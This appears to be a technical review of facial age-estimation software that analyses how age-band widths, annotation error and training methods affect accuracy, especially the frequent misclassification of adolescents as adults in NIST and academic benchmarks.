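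So the low error that Ren and colleagues found at 20 to 34 may be a feature of models trained on web photographs, which include many young adults. Only the two CyberLink programs show the rise in error by the mid-forties that SwinAge's results would suggest. None of this is evidence against SwinAge's results for people over 60, for whom errors in the benchmark were also large.

### From years to bands

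An error in years does no harm to a band classifier unless it carries a person across a boundary, and how often that happens depends on the width of the band. Suppose that people are spread evenly over a band w years wide with a neighbour on each side, and that errors are much the same across the band. An overestimate of e years moves everyone in the top e years of the band into the band above, which is a share e / w of the people in it. An underestimate of e years does the same at the bottom. Averaged over all errors, this gives

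share placed in the wrong band = MAE / w

provided that no error is larger than the band is wide.

By this formula, SwinAge would misplace a larger share of adolescents than of people aged 45 to 64, even though its age estimates for adolescents were off by about half as many years. The 13 to 20 band covers eight years, so if the error of 2.07 years at 15 to 20 held for the whole band, SwinAge would misplace 2.07 / 8, or 26%, of the people in it. The 45 to 64 band covers 20 years, so with an error of 3.75 to 4.44 years, SwinAge would misplace 19% to 22%. These are estimates from published averages, since Athar and colleagues did not sort people into these bands. The *Age-Classification-SigLIP2* report described earlier shows the same order, with 30% of teenagers missed and 17% of people aged 45 to 64.

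Band width only partly explains why the programs are less accurate for adolescents. Hanaoka and colleagues also report the share of estimates that fall within three years of the correct age, a margin that is the same for every age. Five of the six programs in the table above did worse on this measure at 17 than at 45. For the third Czech program, the shares were 35% at 17 and 60% at 45. Cognitec's program was the exception, with 67% at 17 and 58% at 45.

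Converting in the other direction, from bands to years, can mislead. Four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested choose among eight or nine bands, and their error averaged 15 years. Ren and colleagues attribute this mainly to the bands and estimate the unavoidable error at about 6 years for eight bands covering a century. That estimate looks too high. Eight equal bands would each be 12.5 years wide, so a classifier that always chose the right band and answered with its middle year would be off by at most 6.25 years, and by about 3.1 on average. Most of the 15-year error must have another cause, such as choosing the wrong band, sometimes a distant one.

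### FairFace on photographs with known ages

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tests how often the FairFace classifier assigns the correct age band to faces in three collections of real photographs, using five bands (0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59 and 60+). This was to check whether the classifier could be trusted on computer-generated faces.

FairFace chose the right age band for 86% of pictures in FACES, a set of young, middle-aged and older adults showing different expressions. FACES has no children or adolescents, so the evaluation also included APPA-REAL and FG-NET, where accuracy was lower. Accuracy across all three datasets was 73%. If that is an unweighted average of the three, accuracy on the two added datasets averaged about 66%.

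FairFace was most accurate on children, so this drop is not proof that young people are the hardest to classify. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring bands, such as 20–39 and 40–59. The two added datasets also differ from FACES in other ways, including the kind of photograph.

Part of the error may come from the labels, because FairFace learned apparent ages rather than true ones. Athar and colleagues tested one version of SwinAge on APPA-REAL, which records both, and found an error of 4.75 years against true ages and 4.22 years against apparent ages.

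*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also tested FairFace on faces that image models had generated when asked for, say, a "teenager" or an "old" person. Mistakes again stayed within neighbouring bands, and FairFace did comparatively well on the 60+ band. This is an easier test than real photographs, because an image model asked for an old person will probably draw someone who looks unmistakably old, while many real people of 62 don't look that old.

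The nine-band classifier that dima806 trained on FairFace's data recognised only 18% of people over 70. The choice of bands can account for much of the difference between this and the good result for the 60+ band. Mistaking a 75-year-old for a 65-year-old counts as an error in the nine-band scheme, which separates 60–69 from 70+, but not in the five-band scheme, where both ages fall in 60+. The nine-band classifier could therefore be poor at recognising people over 70 and still be fairly good at recognising people over 60.

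The table compares these results. The last three rows come from developers' reports, and the test images used in them may overlap with the training images.

| Study | Measure | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athar and colleagues, SwinAge | Error in years | 45 to 75 | 0 to 5 |
| Ren and colleagues, language models | Error in years | Under 5 and over 65 | 20 to 34 |
| Ren and colleagues, specialised models | Error in years | Under 5, over 65 and often 35 to 64 | 20 to 34 |
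| Hanaoka and colleagues, ages 0 to 17 only | Error in years | 13 to 17 for 27 of 33 programs | 0 to 5 for 27 of 33 programs |
| *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, FairFace on real photographs | Share in the right band | None named; 20–39 and 40–59 often confused | Children |
| *Age-Classification-SigLIP2*, five bands | Recall | 13 to 20 | 21 to 44 |
| *faces age detection*, three bands | Recall | YOUNG | OLD |
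| *faces age detection*, three bands | Precision | MIDDLE | YOUNG |

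## How do band widths and boundaries create confusion with neighbours?

Part of the difference in recall between bands comes from their widths. Even if the program judges every age equally well, it misclassifies a larger share of people from narrow bands than from wide bands into neighbouring bands.

### Recall from error and width

Under the rule applied to SwinAge above, a band w years wide with two neighbours loses a share MAE / w of its members. This loss can be split into members placed in too high a band and members placed in too low a band. The rule still assumes that ages are spread evenly across the band, and that errors are smaller than w and about the same at every age.

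Average the overestimates over everybody in the band, counting zero for people whose age the program underestimated, and do the same for the underestimates. The two averages add up to the MAE, and the first minus the second is the bias. The average overestimate is therefore (MAE + bias) / 2, and the average underestimate is (MAE − bias) / 2. Dividing by the width gives

share pushed up = (MAE + bias) / 2w

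share pushed down = (MAE − bias) / 2w

recall = 1 − MAE / w

| MAE | Bias | Band width | Pushed up | Pushed down | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 8 years | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 4 years | 0 | 10 years | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 years | +2 years | 10 years | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 4 years | 0 | 20 years | 10% | 10% | 80% |

For a given MAE, bias changes where the missed people go but not how many there are.

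If errors are equally large, a narrow band loses a larger share of its members to its neighbours than a wide one, because it has fewer people between its two boundaries. Suppose a crowd has 100 people at each year of age, and a program estimates their ages with an MAE of 4 years and no bias. The program then puts about 200 people on the wrong side of each boundary in each direction, wherever the boundary is. A ten-year band loses about 400 of its 1,000 members over its two boundaries, while a twenty-year band loses about 400 of its 2,000.

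The lowest and highest bands can lose people over only one boundary. With the same program, a twenty-year band at either end has a recall of 90%, compared with 80% for one in the middle. Bias affects the end bands more, because in a middle band fewer losses over one boundary offset the extra losses over the other. If the program underestimated ages by 3 years on average, still with an MAE of 4, the highest band would lose 17.5% of its members and the lowest only 2.5%.

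### How well the formula fits published results

Kuprashevich and Tolstykh (2023) trained the original version of MiVOLO to estimate age in years, then sorted its estimates into FairFace's bands without retraining it. Its MAE on three other datasets was 3.7 to 4.1 years, for which the formula gives a recall of 59% to 63% in a ten-year band. Its accuracy on FairFace was 61.07%, within that range. Some of this agreement is luck, since three of FairFace's nine bands are not ten years wide and the system's MAE on a fourth dataset was 5.55 years. But the classifier published with FairFace, which was trained on those bands, did no better, with an accuracy of 59.7%.

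Athar and colleagues report how often SwinAge put people on the wrong side of ages 5, 18 and 60. Each group in the table below is an end band, so an unbiased model should put a fraction MAE / 2w of its members on the wrong side.

| People | Width | MAE near the boundary | Predicted loss | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 5 years | 0.75 years | 7.5% | 4.95% |
| Under 18 | 18 years | 2.07 years | 5.75% | 5.67% |
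| 60 to 75 | 15 years | 3.76 years | 12.5% | 21.39% |

The prediction for under-18s is almost exact. For people over 60, the assumption of no bias evidently does not hold. To place 21.39% of them in a younger band, SwinAge would have to underestimate the whole group's ages by an average of 3.2 years, which is about 85% of its total error. The network trained on nobody older than 75, and some people who declare an age over 60 are younger. Both of these problems, described earlier, would lead to underestimates.

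The formula can also be used to calculate the MAE that would produce a given recall. In the March 2025 report on the five-band classifier, the recall of 70.3% for ages 13 to 20 implies an MAE of 2.4 years, and the 83.2% for ages 45 to 64 implies 3.4 years. Both are plausible. But the 97.7% for ages 21 to 44 implies an MAE of about half a year, whereas the six programs in the NIST table above were off by 2.9 to 4.6 years between ages 25 and 45. A classifier trained on bands does not have to estimate an age first, and it can favour one band when an image is ambiguous. This one may have favoured the 21 to 44 band because that band held more than half of the images.

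The formula also fails for very narrow bands. FairFace's 0 to 2 band is three years wide, so an MAE of 4 years would give a recall below zero. An error equal to the band's width already moves a person out of the band, and a larger error has no further effect on recall, so the correct calculation counts every error larger than w as exactly w. The correction is small for wider bands. If errors follow a bell curve with an MAE of 4 years, about one in twenty is larger than ten years, and recall in a ten-year band is 61% instead of 60%.

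### The same errors in different bands

Redrawing the bands can change which one is hardest to classify. Suppose a program has no bias and an MAE of 2 years up to age 20, 3 years from 21 to 44, and 4 years from 45 onwards. The table shows the formula's results for three schemes. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of bias in models that handle images and text, uses the third scheme, which merges FairFace's nine bands into "young", "adult" and "old". For the calculation, the "old" band ends at 79.

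| Scheme | Band | Width | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bands | 13–20 | 8 years | 75% |
| | 21–44 | 24 years | 87.5% |
| | 45–64 | 20 years | 80% |
| Ten-year bands | 10–19 | 10 years | 80% |
| | 30–39 | 10 years | 70% |
| | 50–59 | 10 years | 60% |
| Three bands | 0–19 ("young") | 20 years | 95% |
| | 20–49 ("adult") | 30 years | about 88% |
| | 50–79 ("old") | 30 years | 93% |

The program makes the same errors in years under every scheme. Adolescents are the hardest to place in the five-band scheme, but with ten-year bands, people in their fifties are harder to place than adolescents or people in their thirties. In the three-band scheme, the second and third bands are the widest, but the second has the lowest recall because it is the only band with two boundaries.

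In the five-band scheme, the 13 to 20 band is two fifths as wide as the 45 to 64 band. A program will therefore have lower recall for adolescents unless its MAE for them is no more than two fifths of its MAE for the older band.

### What wide bands cost

Wide bands raise recall, but a correct answer is then less precise about a person's age. If ages are spread evenly within a band of width w, a program that answers with the midpoint of the correct band is off by w / 4 on average, which gives the 3.1 years mentioned earlier for a 12.5-year band.

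Ren and colleagues say this drawback explains why their four band models had an average error of 15.00 years, while ten networks that estimate age in years directly had an average error of 8.52 years.

Rounding estimates to the midpoint of a band adds too little error to explain the gap. It sometimes cancels part of a program's other error, so the two do not simply add up. If a program's errors follow a bell curve and average 8.52 years, rounding every estimate to the midpoint of a 12.5-year band would raise the average to about 9.0 years, an increase of about half a year, while the gap is nearly six and a half years.

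Results on individual datasets also count against the explanation. CACD, a collection of celebrity photographs, covers ages 14 to 62. Always choosing the nearest Adience band and guessing its midpoint would give an error of at most nine years for anyone under 60. The four models were off by 14.9 to 20.3 years on average on CACD. FaceXFormer's average error was 20.31 years there and 7.35 years on FG-NET, although it used the same bands for both.

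FaceXFormer also classified 49.8% of adults as under 18. Rounding to a band's midpoint could explain this error for an 18-year-old whose band has a midpoint of 15, but not for half of all adults. Either the model predicted bands that were far too young, or the benchmark matched its outputs to the wrong bands.

A program can avoid some of the rounding by multiplying each band's midpoint by that band's probability and adding up the results. The 16-year-old in the first example had probabilities of 0.03, 0.45, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01. The most probable band, 21 to 44, has a midpoint of 33. If 75 stands for the oldest band, the weighted average is about 26, which is ten years too high but much closer than 33.

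### Gaps, the age of 18 and vague names

The Adience bands skip 22 of the 60 ages from 0 to 59, so the test leaves out many of the people who are hardest to place. For example, it excludes people aged 21 to 24, because one band ends at 20 and the next starts at 25.

If errors follow a bell curve with an MAE of 4 years, and an estimate in a gap between bands counts towards the nearer band, recall for ages 15 to 20 would be about 57%. Without gaps on either side, it would be about 43%. The gaps between Adience's bands may help to explain why the original MiVOLO was right for 68.69% of faces on Adience and 61.07% on FairFace, even though most of Adience's bands are narrower. In ordinary use, a classifier with Adience's bands will always be wrong about a 22-year-old, because no band includes that age.

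Age bands can also lack a boundary where a user needs one. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, point out that bands such as 10–19 and 15–20 include 18, so their labels cannot separate minors from adults. Three of the six ages in the 15–20 band are under 18, as are five of the eight in the 13–20 band and eight of the ten in the 10–19 band. Even a classifier with perfect recall for these bands could not determine whether a person in them is a minor.

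The same difficulty arises with software that returns a range of ages. Amazon's Rekognition service gives a lower and an upper age for each face, and Kireev and colleagues tried two rules for deciding from these whether a person was a child. When they counted a person as a child if the lower age was under 18, they found 64.1% of the images that showed children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. When they used the midpoint of the range instead, they found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%, which halved the false alarms without any change to the age software. Most of the missed children have little to do with the choice of rule, since the collection deliberately includes drawings, statues and bodies without a visible face.

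Band names such as "young" and "middle" don't show where the boundaries are. A 40-year-old is "young" in Haffar and colleagues' celebrity dataset, "middle" in the Indian film database and "adult" in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*. A low recall for "middle" is hard to interpret without knowing which ages it covers.

### When the label is a guess

Boundaries cause a second kind of error if the labels come from people's guesses. An annotator who guesses that a 31-year-old is 28 puts the face in the wrong ten-year band, and a classifier that correctly answers "30 to 39" is then marked wrong.

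Kuprashevich and Tolstykh measured how accurate such guesses are. Among the pictures that annotators labelled for LAGENDA, they hid control pictures drawn from 3,000 photographs of celebrities with known ages. The average annotator was off by 7.22 years and the best by 4.54. The plain average of several guesses for each picture was off by 4.77 years, and the most common guess by 5.70. A weighted average, which counts guesses from annotators with a good record more heavily, was off by 3.47 years.

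That last figure is puzzling because, under the published weighting formula, an annotator off by 4.54 years counts only about 8% more than one off by 7.22 years, so the weighted average should be close to the plain one. Annotators who saw very few control pictures and happened to guess them well could receive much larger weights. But the same guesses would then determine both the weights and the score, which would make the method look better than it is. The plain average's error of 4.77 years is a safer guide to how accurate annotators can be.

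If labels in ten-year bands were off by that much, a program that always gave the true age would match them for only about 52% of faces. With an error of 3.47 years, it would match them for about 65%. These figures may not carry over to FairFace, whose workers chose a band instead of a year and had to agree with each other. Celebrities may also be unusually hard to judge. The guesses of 43 annotators were off by an average of 16 years for a picture of the actress Marcia Cross at about 53.

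Checking FairFace's labels could not have removed all such mistakes. Kärkkäinen and Joo rechecked faces where a model trained on the first labels disagreed with the annotators. If people of a certain appearance look younger than they are, the annotators and the model would tend to make the same mistake, and nobody would recheck the face. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace's age bands to study unequal accuracy, describes people as "black-annotated" as a reminder that outsiders assigned the labels. The age labels need the same caution because outsiders assigned them too.

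### Training that takes distance into account

Suppose two networks are shown a photo of a 16-year-old, and each gives the correct band, 13 to 20, a probability of 0.45. One puts the remaining 0.55 on 21 to 44, and the other puts it on 65 and over. The standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct band. It is 0.80 for both networks because it does not depend on the order of the bands. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh give this as a reason to estimate age in years instead.

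The extra penalty that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues introduced does distinguish the two networks. It is

λ × [p_1 × ((1 − y) / (K − 1))² + … + p_K × ((K − y) / (K − 1))²]

where y is the number of the correct band, K is the number of bands and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ = 20, because stronger penalties brought little further gain. With five bands, the total penalty is 1.49 for the network that leans towards 21 to 44 and 6.99 for the one that leans towards 65 and over.

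This penalty is measured in bands, not years. Confusing Adience's two youngest bands, whose midpoints are four years apart, counts as a one-step error, and so does confusing its 25–32 and 38–43 bands, whose midpoints are 12 years apart. With it, one-off accuracy rose for all three networks that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tested on whole faces. Exact accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.5% for the smallest network and hardly changed for the other two.

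*Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation* (2026) describes two other families of methods. One of them, ordinal regression, replaces the choice of a band with a series of yes-or-no questions. For the five-band scheme, these would be whether the person is over 12, over 20, over 44 and over 64. A network that mistakes a 16-year-old for a 30-year-old gets one answer wrong, but it gets three wrong if it mistakes them for a 70-year-old, so training penalises the larger mistake more.

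Label distribution learning replaces the single correct age in the training label with a distribution over ages, usually a bell curve. The label for a 20-year-old might put most of its weight on 20 and smaller amounts on nearby ages such as 19 and 21. The loss then penalises the network less for spreading its probability over ages that look alike. With age bands, the label can similarly put some weight on the neighbouring band.

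*D3O* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the network revise these distributions as it learns, so an ambiguous face can end up with a more spread-out target than a clear one. On Adience, standard training of the network reached 64.1% exact accuracy with an average error of 0.42 bands, while the full method reached 69.7% and 0.32 bands.

Most of the remaining errors are off by only one band. With standard training, the classifier put 35.9% of faces in the wrong band. Counting each of these as one band off accounts for 0.359 of the average error of 0.42 bands, and the extra distance of misses by two or more bands added the other 0.06. With the full method, that extra distance added only about 0.02, a fall of roughly two thirds, while the share of wrong answers fell by about a sixth.

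Dong and colleagues also simulated annotators' mistakes by moving between 10% and 50% of the training labels into a neighbouring band, while leaving the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell for all three methods they compared, but most slowly for their own.

*Contrastive Order Learning* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2026) trains the network's internal representation of faces by pulling faces of similar age together and pushing others apart, with a force that grows with the square of the age difference. Its average error on Adience was 0.26 bands, the same as a method from 2025. On MORPH, its average error was 1.96 years, compared with 2.08 for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On the four other datasets, its error was within a tenth of a year of the best earlier result. By the recall formula, a difference of a tenth of a year in error changes recall in a ten-year band by one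 percentage point.

It is doubtful whether such small gains come from the treatment of distance. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2023) compared standard training with several ordinal and distribution methods, using the same network, images and training-test split. Three of these methods were significantly better than standard training when the networks started from random weights, but none was when the networks had first been trained on a large collection of other images. The comparison used single years of age and did not tune the methods, so it does not rule out a benefit for wide bands or from a carefully tuned method.

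They also found that only about a tenth of the papers that use MORPH keep all pictures of a person in either the training set or the test set. Under that rule, standard training had an error of 2.81 years. Results near 2 years may therefore be partly due to testing on people whose faces the network had already seen in training.

Other choices mattered far more than the training method in these experiments. On AgeDB's celebrity photographs, the special methods had errors between 5.78 and 5.90 years, compared with 5.81 for standard training. Shrinking the pictures from 256 to 64 pixels across raised the error of standard training to 8.43 years.

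## Why are adolescents taken for adults?

Band width explains some of the missed teenagers, but not why most were classified as older. A classifier could misplace people from the 13 to 20 band in either direction, yet *Age-Classification-SigLIP2* classified at least 473 of its 528 missed teenagers as 21 or older. Two factors probably combine to cause this. Faces of the same age differ a great deal during puberty and then change little, which makes errors large. A program's training, particularly how few minors it included, then tends to skew these errors towards older ages.

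### How a face changes between 10 and 20

A child's braincase is close to adult size by about age six, but the lower face keeps growing for years. Between about 10 and 20, the lower jaw grows downwards and forwards, which lengthens the face and makes the chin more prominent. The nose gets longer and its bridge higher, and the cheeks lose some of their fullness. The eyes hardly grow, so they look smaller in the larger face. The skin becomes oilier and coarser, often with acne. In boys, the jaw and the ridge above the eyes also become heavier, and facial hair appears.

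These changes are more closely tied to puberty than to age. Puberty usually starts between 8 and 13 in girls and between 9 and 14 in boys. Growth is fastest at about 12 in girls and 14 in boys, although a year or two earlier or later is normal. Most girls' faces have nearly finished growing by 15 or 16, while many boys' jaws keep growing until 18 or later.

Suppose one 15-year-old boy grew fastest at 12, and another will grow fastest at 16. The first is three years past his growth peak, like an average boy of 17. The second is a year away from his, like an average boy of 13. Their faces are about four years apart in maturity. Two healthy five-year-olds rarely differ by nearly that much.

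If a measure of facial appearance rises by r units per year, and people of the same age typically differ from their average by s units, a program's age estimate based on that measure will be off by roughly s / r years. At five, s is small and r is large, but by 15 s is much larger. By the late teens r is small, because a girl of 17 whose face has stopped growing differs from a woman of 21 only by slight changes in her skin and cheeks. Athar and colleagues' explanation for the large errors after 45 depends on the same two quantities.

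The most accurate programs in the NIST test show the pattern that the formula predicts. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for visa photographs, the error of a program from Regula rose from 1.06 years at age 10 to 1.73 at 13 and 2.21 at 16. It was 2.20 at 17 and 2.6 for people aged 18 to 24. Programs from Cognitec and Idemia followed nearly the same curve. These figures are consistent with the growth explanation but don't test it, because Hanaoka and colleagues had no record of each person's stage of puberty. A direct test would compare early and late developers of the same age.

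### Which way the errors run

Many programs overestimate adolescents' ages more often than they underestimate them. Differences in the timing of puberty should make errors larger in both directions rather than cause this bias, since early developers look older than they are and late developers look younger.

One example is the program from the US company ROC whose large errors on babies could only be overestimates. Its estimates were still off by 6.32 years at age five and by 4.00 years at 13, where only 0.7% were within a year of the correct age. It evidently estimated most 13-year-olds to be about 17.

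Large overestimates also occur on the standardised photographs that US immigration offices take of applicants. The table shows the share of people the 33 programs judged to be 25 or older.

| Correct age | Lowest program | Median program | Highest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

The median program therefore estimated that about one 17-year-old in 13 was at least 25. Its typical error on these photographs, measured on people aged 18 to 24, was about 3.2 years. If errors of that size followed a bell curve with no bias, only 2% to 3% of 17-year-olds would get an estimate that high.

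Ren and colleagues report the false adult rate, the share of people under 18 whom a system classifies as 18 or older, for the models in their benchmark. Among the eight multimodal language models they list, the rate ranged from 16% (Seed-1.6) to 29% (Kimi-K2.5). MiVOLO, a specialised model, had a rate of 21%. Most other specialised models had much higher rates, ranging from 39% for Herosan-Age to 100% for SSR-Net, with DEX at 61% and DeepFace at 99%.

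These percentages come from only about 104 minors. Seed-1.6 misjudged 17 of them, so with sampling error alone, its true rate could be anywhere between about 10% and 25%. MiVOLO misjudged 22 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20, a difference of only two people. The rate also covers everyone under 18, including toddlers. If half of the 104 were under 13 and Gemini judged all of those correctly, its false adult rate for teenagers would be 38%.

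The benchmark is weak evidence that the better models tend to overestimate age. Gemini classified only 1.4% of adults as under 18, but that figure was bound to be low because most of the adults were well over 18. By count, Gemini classified 20 minors as adults and about 14 adults as minors. The tendency is clear for DEX, which misclassified 63 minors and about 12 adults, and for DeepFace, which misclassified 103 minors and no adults.

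While building a camera system to look for working children, Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, found the same fault in DeepFace and another open-source tool, InsightFace. For children aged 5 to 12, both tools' average age estimates were between 27 and 35.

Training can produce this tendency. When a face could belong to a 17-year-old or a 21-year-old, a network does best on its training images by favouring whichever age was more common among similar faces. If those faces included ten young adults for every 17-year-old, answering "adult" every time would be right for ten in eleven of them but wrong for every 17-year-old. Most face collections contain few minors. SwinAge, which had many children in its training data, misclassified no more under-18s than an unbiased program would.

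### Girls, boys and place of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues tested 33 programs, and 30 of them classified girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys of the same age. Yoti's first program made this error for 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. Girls mature earlier, so more of them have nearly adult faces at a given age, and some also wear make-up.

If girls are taken for adults more often because they mature earlier, the relative gap should narrow once boys have caught up, and for most programs it did. The first program from the Czech Technical University judged 2.5% of girls and 0.6% of boys aged 14 to 17 to be at least 28, a ratio of about four. When people aged 18 to 20 were included, the figures were 5.2% and 2.9%, a ratio of less than two. This is only modest support, because ratios between very small percentages tend to shrink as the percentages grow.

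Place of birth made as much difference as sex, but differences in the faces themselves are a poor explanation for the effect of birthplace. The same Czech program judged 46% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 4% of those born in Eastern Europe. For Dermalog's program 001, the figures were 13% for East Africa and 31% for Eastern Europe. If girls from one region simply looked older, both programs should have produced the higher figure for that region. The reversal suggests that the programs had learned different things about the same faces.

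### Studies of the years around 18

Singh, Nagpal and colleagues (2018), in *Are you eligible?*, classified faces as adult or minor. They trained a network to bring its internal description of each face closer to the average for that person's class. The average minor's face looks clearly different from the average adult's, but individuals vary so much that people just below and just above 18 can look alike. Their method was more accurate than earlier algorithms and a commercial system. They found no existing dataset suited to the task, so they assembled a new one that included 307 people under 18.

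A year later, Anda, Lillis and colleagues tested four existing systems on 492 pictures for each year of age from 0 to 25 (*Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning*, 2019). They wanted software that could help police identify children in abuse images. They also trained their own network, DS13K, by adapting DEX. The table shows the share of pictures in each age band that each system classified correctly.

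| Band | Amazon Rekognition | Microsoft Azure | How-Old.net | DEX | DS13K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 88% | 69% | 78% | 0% | 77% |
| 6–10 | 43% | 66% | 49% | 13% | 44% |
| 11–15 | 40% | 15% | 24% | 25% | 16% |
| 16–17 | 15% | 0% | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| 18–25 | 87% | 97% | 95% | 89% | 70% |

The four existing systems placed almost no 16- and 17-year-olds in the correct age band. Azure and How-Old.net overestimated at nearly every age, and their overestimates grew between the ages of about 10 and 22. The 16 to 17 band is also only two years wide. Amazon's average error over the whole test was 3.35 years. If its errors followed a bell curve with that average and no bias, its recall in this band would still be only about 19%. The narrow band therefore explains most of Amazon's 15% recall, but it doesn't fully explain Azure's 0%.

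DS13K probably achieved its 68% recall for ages 16 to 17 by putting a great many people in that band whether or not they belonged there. Anda and colleagues present the result as a fourfold improvement on DEX, but the network's average error of 3.96 years would give a recall of about 16% in a band that narrow. DS13K also recognised only 16% of those aged 11 to 15, and its recall for adults was at least 17 percentage points below that of every other system. The precision of the 16 to 17 band would show whether DS13K overused it, but Anda and colleagues report only the share of each band that DS13K got right.

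DS13K had an unweighted average accuracy of 55.3% over the five age bands, compared with 55.0% for Amazon. Weighting each band by its number of pictures gives Amazon an accuracy of about 64% and DS13K about 56%.

Anda and colleagues then combined the outputs of all five systems. The best combination had an average error of 2.43 years and recognised 61% of people aged 16 or 17 and 68% of those aged 18 to 25. These rates were more balanced than any single system's, but the combination may not do as well on new faces, since DS13K had been trained on 80% of the same pictures.

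Seven years later Nowak still had trouble with this age range. The camera system first estimates age with a newer version of MiVOLO, then passes anyone who appears to be under 20 to a second model trained on ages 0 to 12. On 146,735 test images, the errors were:

| Age | Average error | Sent to the children's model |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 3.21 years | 92.4% |
| 13–16 | 5.43 years | 66.2% |
| 17–18 | 5.84 years | 40.7% |
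| 19–30 | 3.96 years | 7.6% |

Nowak calls ages 13 to 18 the hardest for every version of the system, although the error for people over 70 was larger, at 9.79 years. The design causes part of the difficulty, because a model trained only on ages 0 to 12 cannot accurately estimate a 15-year-old's age. It probably underestimates the ages of teenagers.

The newer MiVOLO did better without the second model. On African faces from FairFace, its error for ages 13 to 19 was 5.83 years, compared with 7.37 for the two models together. Its error for ages 20 to 39 was 5.21 years, so it was only slightly less accurate for adolescents than for young adults. Nowak presumably measured these errors from the middle of FairFace's ten-year bands, so even a perfect program would be scored as off by about 2.5 years.

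### How small the error can get

NIST ranks programs separately on ages 13 to 16, because some online services have to distinguish these users from younger children and adults. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* gives errors between 2.495 and 5.188 years for the first six programs, in May 2024. Averaging the errors Hanaoka and colleagues report for each of the four ages gives the same two figures, so this calculation can extend the comparison to later entries.

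| Program | Added to the test | Average error, ages 13–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology 000 | May 2024 | 5.19 years |
| ROC 000 | May 2024 | 4.01 years |
| Yoti 001 | May 2024 | 2.50 years |
| Idemia 001 | September 2024 | 2.17 years |
| ROC 001 | November 2024 | 3.73 years |
| Cognitec 000 | July 2025 | 2.27 years |
| Regula 000 | August 2025 | 2.01 years |

The lowest of these errors fell by about a fifth in 15 months, and the leading developer keeps changing. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that Yoti had the lowest error in July 2025. ROC (2026) reports that its next program, submitted in February 2026, had the lowest error of any developer's latest entry. If Regula's program was still in that ranking, ROC had cut its error from 3.73 years to less than 2.01. Biometric Update reported that a new program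 from Cognitec entered the top five in May 2026.

On the same photographs, the least accurate program in Hanaoka and colleagues' tables was off by 10.6 years on average. Adolescent faces cannot cause most of that error, because Regula's program estimated the ages of the same faces to within about two years. Differences in the timing of puberty may make some error unavoidable, but no more than about two years on average for photographs of this kind.

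An average error of about two years is enough to put many people outside a narrow age band. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports a weighted average error of 1.88 years and a true positive rate of 0.57 for a program that Yoti submitted in September 2024. That rate is presumably the share of people aged 13 to 16 whose estimates also fell in that range. If the errors were unbiased, followed a bell curve and averaged 1.88 years, 55% of estimates would fall within a four-year band. The narrowness of the band is therefore enough to explain this program's misses, without any tendency to overestimate age.

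### How well people judge the same ages

People also find adolescents' ages hard to judge, but the evidence for this is limited. Anda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ferguson and Wilkinson in which people judged the ages of young faces poorly. People were more accurate for girls at the younger ages and for boys after 11. Girls usually enter puberty first, so this would fit the idea that puberty makes age harder to judge.

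Singh and colleagues cite work from 2013 in which a program outperformed people on FG-NET. Anda and colleagues mention a 2014 program with an error of 1.47 years, although its developers tested it on just 50 pictures of girls aged 10 to 19. Anda and colleagues also call their combined system comparable with expert human estimators, but their experiments included no human judges.

These comparisons are all older than the programs in the current NIST test, so they can't show how far ahead of people the best software now is at ages 13 to 16. Comparing Regula's 2.01 years with the 7.22 years of Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's annotators would exaggerate the gap, because the annotators judged celebrities of many ages in much more varied pictures.

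### Clothing, make-up and the photograph

Make-up is a plausible reason why programs overestimate girls' ages, but Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure its effect. A test would need pictures of the same girls with and without make-up.

The role of clothing is equally uncertain. Ren and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that language models judge age partly by clothes, including school uniforms, which would point to adolescence. By the same reasoning, adult clothes could make a teenager seem older. But clothing cannot be the main cause of the worst errors. Nowak gave InsightFace and DeepFace only cropped faces, and their average error for children up to 16 was still between 18.7 and 22.9 years.

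Researchers have tested more thoroughly how the photograph itself affects age estimates, though mostly on adults. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since he was 19. His pose stayed the same, as did his camera for long periods, while his clothes, hair and lighting varied. Estimates for consecutive days differed by roughly one to three years on average, depending on the program.

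The size of the error also depends on where an official takes the picture. Of the 33 programs, 22 had larger errors for people aged 18 to 24 on webcam pictures from border crossings than on immigration-office photographs. The program that was off by 10.6 years at ages 13 to 16 was off by 10.5 years at ages 18 to 24 on the same visa photographs, but by only 3.7 years on immigration-office ones. Its errors on teenagers are therefore probably due more to the visa pictures, some of which are photographs of prints, than to adolescence.

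In a trial on a farm in Zimbabwe, Nowak tested lighting with a camera setting that brightens dark areas, switching it on or off every 20 minutes. Estimated ages were lower with the setting on, and were still 0.8 to 1.8 years lower among faces of similar size and brightness. Nowak could not tell how much of this difference was error, because the system also detected children in the brighter pictures whom it had previously missed, and nobody had recorded the ages of the people on camera.

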